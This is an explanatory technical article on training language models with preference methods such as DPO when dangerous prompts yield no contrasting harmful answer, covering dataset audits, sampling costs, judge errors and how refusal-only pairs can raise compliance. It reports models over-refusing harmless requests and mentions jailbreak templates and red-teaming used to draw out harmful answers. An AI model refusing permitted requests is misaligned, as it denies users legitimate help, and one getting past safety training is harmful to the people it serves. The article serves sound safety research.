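# Preference learning for dangerous prompts that offer no contrasting response

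## Why some dangerous prompts yield no preference pair

Preference learning methods train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more useful and to keep it from helping people do harm. The data normally come as preference pairs, each consisting of a question, two answers, and a label on the answer preferred by a person or by another model acting as judge. In safety training, the preferred answer is typically safe and the other unsafe, according to *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

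Many dangerous questions yield no preference pair, because a well-behaved model always refuses them and a badly behaved one always complies. The developer may also have good reasons not to write the missing answer. The lack of a pair causes trouble because of the arithmetic of the training method.

### Prompts, responses and labels

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. The model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny and people work with logarithms instead. The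 probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if one response loses probability, others must gain it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more likely. Training minimizes the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y after prompt x. SFT doesn't use bad responses. Preference training usually starts from an SFT model, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far training has changed the probabilities. The reference model's probabilities are written π_ref(y|x).

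Next come the labels. The developer samples two responses to a prompt and a labeller picks one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To turn picks into something a model can train on, they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one response winning depends on the two rewards:

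P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if the rewards differ by 2, the response with the higher reward has an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it.

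### The term that cancels

The older way to use such labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer fits a separate reward model to the labels, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the reference model. The second stage maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues found that a developer can skip the reward model altogether. Their method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and the derivation is short.

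It begins from a known result: the model that best satisfies this objective has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response and scale it up or down according to the reward. The scaled numbers no longer add up to 1, so divide them by their sum:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over every possible response y

Nobody can list every possible response, and even estimating Z(x) is expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

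r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. The second term, β log Z(x), doesn't depend on the response y, so it has the same value whether the model refuses the prompt or answers it with a recipe.

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻ to the same prompt. The formula uses only the difference of the two rewards, so β log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and is gone. What is left contains only quantities that a computer can work out from the two models, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs:

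−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

Each training step on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

A hypothetical example shows how much the cancelled term can matter. Suppose β is 1 and each of two prompts has only two possible responses, a refusal with true reward 2 and a harmful answer with true reward 0. The reference model refuses one prompt 99 times in 100 and the other once in 100.

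| | Reference model refuses 99% | Reference model refuses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β log Z(x) | 1.99 | 0.06 |
| Implicit reward of the refusal | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Implicit reward of the harmful answer | −1.99 | −0.06 |
| Gap between the two | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gap is 2 for both prompts, as it should be. The refusal alone scores 0.01 on the first prompt and 1.94 on the second, although it is equally good on both. The model could hardly refuse the first prompt more than it already did.

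A developer who has only one response therefore needs another baseline in place of the second. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the relation to show that the implicit reward of the best model equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), an offset that varies from prompt to prompt. Older reinforcement learning methods also needed a baseline. According to Rafailov and colleagues, some trained an extra network to estimate it, which can be hard to do well, and others used the reward of one human-written response, in effect a single-sample estimate of the normalising term. The KTO method, which doesn't need pairs, measures each response against a shared reference point.

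Rafailov and colleagues also prove that two reward functions which differ only by a prompt-dependent offset lead to the same best model. The offset can still matter here, because that result assumes that the rewards of all responses to the prompt are known up to the shared offset. A single refusal labelled "good" doesn't show how its reward compares with that of any other response. The choice of loss also matters. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that pairwise losses are unaffected by a uniform shift of all the scores for one prompt, while pointwise losses, which raise or lower each response's score separately, generally do shift them.

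Even a proper preference pair doesn't control the probability of responses outside the pair. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) give a toy case in which the reference model assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to responses A, B and C, and the only label prefers B to A. The loss falls as long as B becomes more likely relative to A, even if both lose probability. The lost probability then goes to C, which the labeller did not judge. They add a penalty that holds the combined probability of A and B roughly steady, because one pair per prompt is too little to estimate the normalising constant Z(x) properly. If A and B are both refusals, C may well be the harmful answer, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can make a model refuse less.

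### Three ways to lack a contrast

An all-refusal prompt is one for which every sampled response is a refusal. Developers should expect such prompts when a model has already had decent safety training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of language models, build preference pairs. They sample four responses per prompt, have a judge model score each for safety from 1 to 5, and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. This works well when the responses differ in safety, but when all four are flat refusals that score 5, there is no highest or lowest scorer to form a pair.

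On an all-harmful prompt, every sampled response is harmful, so none is fit to be preferred. The model may have had no safety training, or an attacker may have found a phrasing that reliably gets past that training. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, object to the assumption of paired data partly for this reason. They list safety assurance, along with code and mathematics, among the tasks where every generation may be a failure. A pairing rule can still rank the harmful responses and label the mildest one preferred, but this trains the model towards a harmful answer.

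Sometimes a prompt has only one response. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's annotators created data for the Llama 2 chat models by writing both an adversarial prompt and a safe answer to it. A complaint about a deployed model also supplies one prompt and one response, but the response is bad. Having only one response is the mildest of the three shortages, since the developer can sample more. When the responses to a prompt are all refusals or all harmful, more sampling mostly returns more of the same.

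Careful data cleaning makes the shortage worse. *Patching LLM Like Software*, a 2025 paper on small add-on safety updates, notes that raw model outputs often give pairs with hardly any difference in safety, or with a "preferred" response that is unsafe. Its filter keeps a pair only if the risk scores of the two responses differ by more than a set margin, which removes pairs of refusals, and the preferred response scores below a risk ceiling, which removes pairs of harmful answers. The remaining pairs give DPO a clearer signal, but the filter is most likely to remove the prompts a developer may worry about most, those that always draw harmful answers and those where a single harmful answer would be grave.

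### Why the missing answer stays missing

The obvious way to get a contrasting response for a prompt that draws only refusals is to write the harmful answer by hand. Developers accept harmful text in their datasets for much unpleasant material, since an insult in a training file does limited damage. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that safety preference datasets, unlike text scraped from the web, deliberately include harmful content written by models.

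Meta's annotation guidelines for Llama 2 cite "giving detailed instructions on making a bomb" as an example of a response that may be helpful but is still unsafe. Such instructions work just as well when someone reads them in a dataset as when a chatbot supplies them. To write a realistic dispreferred answer to a question about a pathogen or a nerve agent, somebody has to produce a working protocol, and others have to check it, store it, copy it between machines and keep it from leaking. If the protocol is wrong, the model may learn to avoid wrong protocols rather than dangerous ones. This argument isn't based on experiments, but it is enough to make a cautious developer decline to write such an answer.

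Relying on human workers creates further difficulties. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers in the United States red team Anthropic's models, meaning they tried to provoke bad behaviour. Out of concern for the workers, the researchers interviewed specialists in content moderation, warned participants about what they might see, and let them choose topics they could tolerate. The workers reported that they enjoyed the task. The researchers did not know the workers' expertise, which is acceptable when the topic is abusive language, but a lay labeller could not tell a dangerous answer to a technical weapons question from nonsense.

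When a model responds safely, a refusal may already be the best response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if declining to answer is the least harmful behaviour, it is probably very easy to learn and hard to improve on. A model needs only to recognise a harmful request and reply that it can't answer. Once it does so reliably, there is no better response to prefer.

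Refusals vary in quality, so a labeller can often rank two of them. Bai and colleagues wanted a model, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic later told its crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. Meta's guidelines called for the model to deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, then add information where possible. But ranking refusals this way compares only their manner and usefulness, and gives no information about the answer the model must never give.

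### Safety comparisons in 2022 and 2023

The contrast was often missing even in the early public data. In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Workers picked the better reply on the helpfulness task and the more harmful one on the red-teaming task, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. Ganguli and colleagues say they showed two replies because this doubled a worker's chances of catching bad behaviour and because each pick also produced a labelled pair for training. The harmlessness data came to about 44,000 comparisons, 42,000 of them from a model with only light safety training. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, so the dataset contains no ties.

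The "preferred" reply in this data is the one the worker did not pick as worse, even if it is not good. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so later turns seldom contained a skilful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues concluded that models could learn from the data what to avoid but not what to do. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and advised others to have workers choose the best reply instead.

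Chehbouni and colleagues later measured how good the preferred replies were. They read and sorted by hand a random tenth of the preferred conversations in the harmlessness portion, some 4,200. In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but were preferred because the alternative was worse. They call this an "illusion of choice". If they are right, the pairs in this last group offered no acceptable response.

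*SEAL*, another 2024 audit, rates 94% of preferred replies and 90% of rejected ones harmless across all 160,800 entries of Anthropic's dataset. Its lower harm rate is partly explained by the fact that most of the dataset is helpfulness data on topics such as cooking and history. But the harmlessness portion makes up roughly 27% of the whole, so a 43.7% harm rate there would still make about 12% of all preferred replies harmful, twice what *SEAL* reports. The two audits evidently used different definitions of harm, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. Both still show that the label "preferred" is weak evidence of safety. In *SEAL*'s figures, refusals make up 4.8% of both preferred and rejected replies.

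Meta's data for Llama 2 give the clearest count, because annotators recorded the safety of both replies as well as their preference. To make the two replies differ, Meta sampled them from two different versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling. In 18% of the safety comparisons the preferred reply was safe and the other was not. In 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Even with deliberate efforts at variety, then, more than four comparisons in five had no safe-against-unsafe contrast. (Meta left out cases where the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, so the split describes the data it kept.)

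Meta still used the uncontrasted pairs to train a safety reward model. The model's accuracy depended heavily on how different the replies were. It agreed with annotators on 94.3% of safety comparisons they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure, where guessing would get 50%. Mixing in 10% helpfulness data improved its accuracy most on pairs in which both replies were safe, probably because such replies differ mainly in helpfulness.

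Separate safety labels have since become more common. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with both safety and preference labels. Safety labels at least let a developer find the pairs that lack a contrast, which preference labels alone don't reveal. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in 5,162 medical comparisons that clinicians rated on harmlessness, the preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one 46% of the time. Those were clinical cases and not attacks on a model, so the figure is weak evidence about weapons questions. But it does show that a preference label doesn't guarantee a difference in safety, even when experts do the rating.

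Meta's split counts pairs of replies, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would produce a contrast if sampled more. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten will give two safe replies 81% of the time, so some of the 47% would have produced a contrast with more sampling. The hard cases are the prompts that return only one kind of answer however often the developer samples. What can a model learn from those prompts, and from which signal: a label on a single response, an absolute score, a deliberately constructed contrast, or a comparison with a different prompt?

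## Sorting prompts by the responses they draw

The wording of a prompt doesn't show whether it will yield a preference pair, because that depends on the model. The first practical step is therefore to sample several responses to each prompt from the model, label each response, and sort the prompts by those labels.

### Labels and bins

Three labels for responses are enough for most purposes. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) defines a direct refusal as a response that states the model can't or won't answer, and full compliance as one that follows the instruction completely, even if the result is harmful. It defines safe partial compliance as a response that engages with the request but withholds the dangerous part. For example, a model asked how to make a nerve agent might explain how hospitals treat exposure to one.

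Prompts fall into three bins. A mixed prompt draws at least one harmful answer and at least one acceptable one, which can be used directly as a preference pair. An all-refusal prompt draws only refusals, and an all-harmful prompt draws only harmful answers. Prompts that draw only refusals and safe partial answers belong with the all-refusal prompts when the aim is to teach the model what not to say, because they also lack a harmful answer.

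In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sorted 876 harmful requests this way, drawn from two standard test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen sampled 20 responses per request from each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew more than one label, averaging 24.9%. Much of the variation was between refusals and partial answers. The average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when they were counted as compliance. A developer therefore has to decide how to classify partial answers before sorting, because that choice affects how many prompts count as mixed.

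The prompts with varying labels were often not the most dangerous ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Prompts with plainly harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others. Larsen attributes this pattern to models responding inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, the mixed bin will contain mostly borderline requests, and the gravest ones will mostly be among the all-refusal prompts.

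### How many responses to sample

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99 and otherwise gives a harmful answer. Then n independent responses are all refusals with probability 0.99ⁿ and all harmful with probability 0.01ⁿ, so

P(mixed set) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − 0.01ⁿ

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the same formula for mathematics problems, where a set of answers that are all right or all wrong gives one common training method nothing to learn from. For 10,000 such prompts, the formula gives these yields and costs:

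| Responses per prompt | Chance of a mixed set | Mixed prompts | Responses generated | Responses per mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 198 | 20,000 | 101 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 773 | 80,000 | 104 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 4,744 | 640,000 | 135 |

Finding each mixed prompt takes at least 100 responses, all of which need labels. Sampling a few responses for many prompts requires fewer labeled responses per pair than sampling many for a few, because a second harmful answer to the same prompt adds little. A developer with a fixed list of important prompts can't add more prompts, and needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer to a particular one. Stopping at the first harmful answer avoids some of this sampling. Koyluoglu describes a method for mathematics, Reinforce-Ada, that similarly samples in rounds until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a cap.

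Refusal rates vary from prompt to prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation, which can greatly change the yield of mixed sets. Suppose one prompt in ten draws harmful answers 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average harmful rate is still 1%, and two samples per prompt still give about 2% mixed sets. But 64 samples per prompt give only 10%, compared with 47% if every prompt had a 1% harmful rate, because nine prompts in ten never draw a harmful answer. A small pilot run with many samples per prompt will show whether harmful answers are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few.

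Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, makes labels more varied. In Larsen's test, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B's label changed across five samples rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, which Larsen suggests may be because the text became less coherent. A higher temperature may therefore produce more disagreement between labels without producing more harmful answers.

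A rare harmful answer is worth some effort to find. It is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model in training, so DPO can make the model less likely to repeat something it actually says. An answer from another model may be one that this model would almost never produce. A harmful answer also exposes a weakness that a persistent user can exploit. If 1% of answers are harmful, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test with 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and no special attack. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests.

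On-policy pairs don't always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes a DPO run that paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. The model kept complying with harmful requests, which the report attributes to its strong tendency to comply and the small dataset.

### A multilingual study that kept only natural pairs

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) give the fullest account, in *How I Aligned Your Model*, of what sampling yields after safety training. They wanted safety data in many languages, but models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts. So they had a model replace the harmful phrases in each English prompt with typed blanks, such as one for an illicit substance, translate the harmless-looking template, and then fill in the blanks. Harmful fillings gave attack prompts, local groups or events gave culturally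 localized ones, and innocent fillings gave harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. They produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English originals, and kept the prompts derived from 500 of those originals for testing.

Neuwinger and colleagues first used SFT to teach several open models to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, with general instruction data making up almost three quarters of the mix. They then built pairs for DPO by sampling three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one from the fine-tuned model at temperature 0.8. A judge model labelled every answer. They could form a pair from a harmful prompt only if the sampled answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, they also instructed the model to refuse, so that a rejected answer was always available.

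For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, they kept every pair they found, which came to 58,272. Only 5,088 came from harmful prompts. Most harmful prompts gave none, the researchers write, because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, and they chose not to substitute harmful answers from another model. (Other developers do. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes preference data with unsafe answers from five open models, some of them obtained with jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get past safety training.)

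| Type of harmful prompt | SFT rows | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Translated harmful prompts | 91,642 | 1,758 |
| Culturally localized | 39,168 | 354 |
| Unwrapped (without a jailbreak wording) | 20,724 | 1,278 |
| Jailbreak-wrapped | 56,258 | 1,698 |

The last two columns probably don't cover the same prompts, so dividing the last by the one before it wouldn't give the share of prompts that produced a pair. Neuwinger and colleagues say they sampled from the prompts of the safety data, but not how many they took. The harmless prompts suggest that they used only part of the data. Nearly every harmless prompt should have given a pair, since a refusal was always available and the model answered most of them. Yet the harmless pairs amount to between 7% and 94% of the SFT rows, depending on the type. We therefore don't know how many harmful prompts were sampled or what share of them gave a pair.

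"Never complied" also means only that none of the three sampled responses was harmful. Three samples will miss a harmful answer 97% of the time if its rate is 1%, and 73% of the time if its rate is 10%. Many of the prompts without a pair may have been ones that sometimes draw harmful answers but happened to draw three refusals.

DPO had its largest effect on false refusals, which are refusals of harmless prompts. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful prompts that drew an answer a judge model labelled unsafe. Except in the jailbreak rows, the figures are averages across the many languages of the translated HarmBench test.

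| Model and measure | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, attack success | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus-8B, false refusals | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-8B, attack success with jailbreaks | 31.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Apertus-8B, false refusals with jailbreak wording | 5.3% | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
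| Olmo-3-7B, attack success | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, false refusals | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

SFT on refusals, which needs no contrasting answer, produced nearly all of the safety gain. It also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, and DPO reversed much of that. The reversal fits the mix of pairs, at least for Apertus, where 91% came from harmless prompts. Attack success also fell further, but the results don't isolate the effect of the 5,088 harmful pairs, because the training runs combined harmful and harmless pairs and the loss included an extra SFT term on the preferred answers.

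The choice of judge also affects these results. Neuwinger and colleagues had other judge models relabel a sample of responses. With every judge, attack success on Apertus fell between SFT and DPO, by half a point to 4 points. On Llama, the judges' labels differed even on whether it rose or fell. A second judge confirmed the fall in false refusals for both models, but the fall did not appear on every test. On OR-Bench, an English test of false refusals, DPO raised the rate for Apertus from 27.4% to 34.6% and for Olmo from 26.4% to 49.8%, while lowering it for Llama. The researchers' judge model labelled about a fifth of that test's prompts as truly harmful, so some of those refusals may have been right. Training also lowered performance in mathematics, mainly during the SFT stage. Apertus's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 63.3% to 51.4% over the two stages.

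### How labelling errors create false pairs

When harmful answers are rare, a judge model's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and one response in 200 is harmful. The 80,000 responses contain about 400 harmful answers and 79,600 refusals. A judge model catches all 400 but wrongly labels 2% of the refusals as harmful, which adds 1,592 false alarms, so only about one in five flagged responses is harmful. About 1,830 prompts appear to draw a mix of harmful answers and refusals, but only about 390 do.

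In the remaining pairs, both responses are refusals. DPO then lowers the probability of a refusal that the judge mislabeled, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because a prompt that the model always refuses has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm with 64 responses, up from 15% with eight.

Actual judges can do worse than this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of them harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false. Some of the responses came from attacks that make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This result somewhat understates the judges' overall accuracy, because the selection left out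 all the plain refusals that the first judge had labelled correctly. But a developer looking for rare harmful answers works with this kind of flagged material.

Keyword rules are even worse, because a response can lack the phrase "I cannot" and still contain nothing harmful. On the 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a rule that looked for standard refusal phrases found a "success" for every request, while manual inspection found one for about 42%.

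Larsen's data show that two capable judges can differ considerably. Of the 30,453 responses that Llama 3.1 70B labelled as refusals, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 940 as compliance. Those 940 were 3% of Llama's refusals and almost a third of all the responses Claude labelled as compliance. No human determined which labels were right. Claude also labelled identical texts inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 had returned exactly the same response five times on 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts Claude didn't give all five copies the same label.

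A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the example above, a second judge with the same 2% error rate would confirm only 32 of the 1,592 false alarms, and 93% of the surviving flags would be real. If it repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, only a third of them would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so the one-third figure may be closer to the truth.

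The paper's advice is to collect several flagged responses per prompt. With the same 2% error rate and 64 samples, requiring at least four flags would exclude 96% of the prompts that the model always refuses and keep 95% of those that draw a harmful answer 10% of the time. It would also discard almost 90% of the prompts with a 1% harmful rate. For those, someone has to read the flagged response. The score margin and risk ceiling used in *Patching LLM Like Software* remove near-ties but not high-confidence mistakes.

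A judge can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal, which puts harmful text on the preferred side. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that human annotators found a substantive answer in 27.2% of 500 responses that its judge had labelled as refusals. The questions were about cultural knowledge, so the rate may not carry over to dangerous prompts. Such an error does limited damage on a mixed prompt with many refusals, because the developer can pick another refusal, but on an all-harmful prompt a single misread answer becomes the preferred response.

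A wrong label on a prompt can reverse the preference in its pair. In the multilingual study, safety experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because the softened version of a prompt still read as harmful. Each pair from a prompt wrongly labelled harmless trains the model to prefer answering a request that it perhaps should refuse. Existing datasets need the same checks. When *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a judge model to filter 92,840 pairs from two public datasets, only 11.8% had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

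### What each bin needs

Prompts that draw both safe and harmful responses can go to DPO or another pairwise method once someone has checked the harmful answer. If there are too few of these prompts, the developer can try more prompts before sampling more responses to each one. Small changes to a prompt may help. Neuwinger and colleagues found that filling in each template only one way missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer.

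For all-harmful prompts, the model gives no safe answer. A person or another model can write a refusal or a safe partial answer, which the developer can use for SFT or pair with one of the model's harmful answers for preference learning. Where no good answer is available, some methods train on the harmful ones alone. The developer should sort the prompts again after SFT, because many of them will have moved to another bin.

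Prompts that draw only refusals are difficult to use because they lack a harmful response for contrast, and nobody wants to write one. Many of these prompts need no further training, and training a model on refusals it already gives may make it refuse harmless requests too. Where a single failure would be grave, the developer can sample more responses, train on the refusals as single labelled examples, or use a harmless prompt as the contrast. A script that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses will pair one refusal with another.

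## What happens when one refusal is preferred to another

When a model gives two refusals to the same prompt, a pairing script can still label one as preferred, perhaps because it is more polite. Razin and colleagues found in 2024 that training on such pairs can make a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, even though the worst likely outcome seems to be a slight change in the tone of its refusals.

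DPO's loss can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the log probability of the dispreferred one falls further. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Several groups had noticed it before, mostly on general chat and mathematics data. Razin and colleagues asked where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For a pair of refusals, displacement is benign if the model refuses in other words and catastrophic if it complies.

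### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The simplest experiments used single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement about whether the end justifies the means and asked the model whether it would say it. Razin and colleagues first trained three small models with SFT on 1,000 of these prompts, with answers such as "No", "Never", "Yes" and "Sure". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair. They discarded runs where the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training couldn't explain the results.

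| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

The figures are averages over runs of the largest fall between any two steps, which may not be the fall at the end of training. When the pair was "Yes" over "No", most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case word. Pairs with similar meanings gave worse results. After five steps of preferring "No" to "Never" on OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and by some amount in all eight runs that the researchers kept. On Llama-3-8B, preferring "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability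 of "Maybe", "No" or "Never" in some runs. The effect was weak on Gemma-2B, where "No" itself gained most in the early steps and "Yeah" gained noticeably in one run of ten.

The rise in "Yes" didn't last. By step 25, nearly all of OLMo-1B's probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which is a separate token, and at step 100 two such variants of "no" shared most of it. So the model ended up disagreeing with the statement again, but a developer who stopped training early could have ended up with a model that agreed.

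Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses, or the SFT stage before DPO. But it also occurred in training on a single prompt with one-token answers, so neither large datasets nor long responses are necessary. It occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama too, so limited capacity probably isn't necessary. The SFT stage isn't necessary either, because in a Gemma-2B model trained without it, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability after five steps in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. IPO, another pairwise loss, also raised the probability of "Yes" on OLMo-1B, by 0.50 after 25 steps.

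### Why the probability can go to "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score.

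Consider a toy model with three tokens and vectors of only two entries. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". If the hidden vector is (1.24, −0.69), the three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Now train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", and suppose for simplicity that only the hidden vector moves. The gap between the two scores grows fastest if the hidden vector moves in the direction of "No" minus "Never":

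(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

Let it move by twice this amount, (0, −2). Each score changes by the dot product of the token's output vector with the move.

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Halfway | After the full move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Never | −2 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

"No" and "Never" have the same positive first entry, while the first entry for "Yes" is negative. The subtraction cancels this entry, so the move leaves out much of what separates refusing from agreeing. Only the second entry is left, where "Yes" happens to be the opposite of "Never", so "Yes" gains whenever "Never" loses. Meanwhile, the difference in log probability between "No" and "Never" grows from 0.69 to 2.69. With β at 1 and the starting model as reference, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, which looks like successful training.

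Halfway through the move, the probability of "No" is slightly higher than at the start, while the probability of "Yes" has nearly tripled. A developer who tracked only the preferred response would see nothing wrong at that point.

The same toy model shows why a pair with a real contrast is safer. Suppose training favors "No" over "Yes" and moves the hidden vector by (4, 2), twice the difference of their output vectors. The score of "No" rises by 4 and that of "Yes" falls by 6, but the score of "Never" rises by 6. The probability of "No" drops to 0.21, an even larger fall than before, and that of "Never" rises to 0.79. The preferred token has been displaced, but the model refuses almost every time because the probability of "Yes" is now close to zero.

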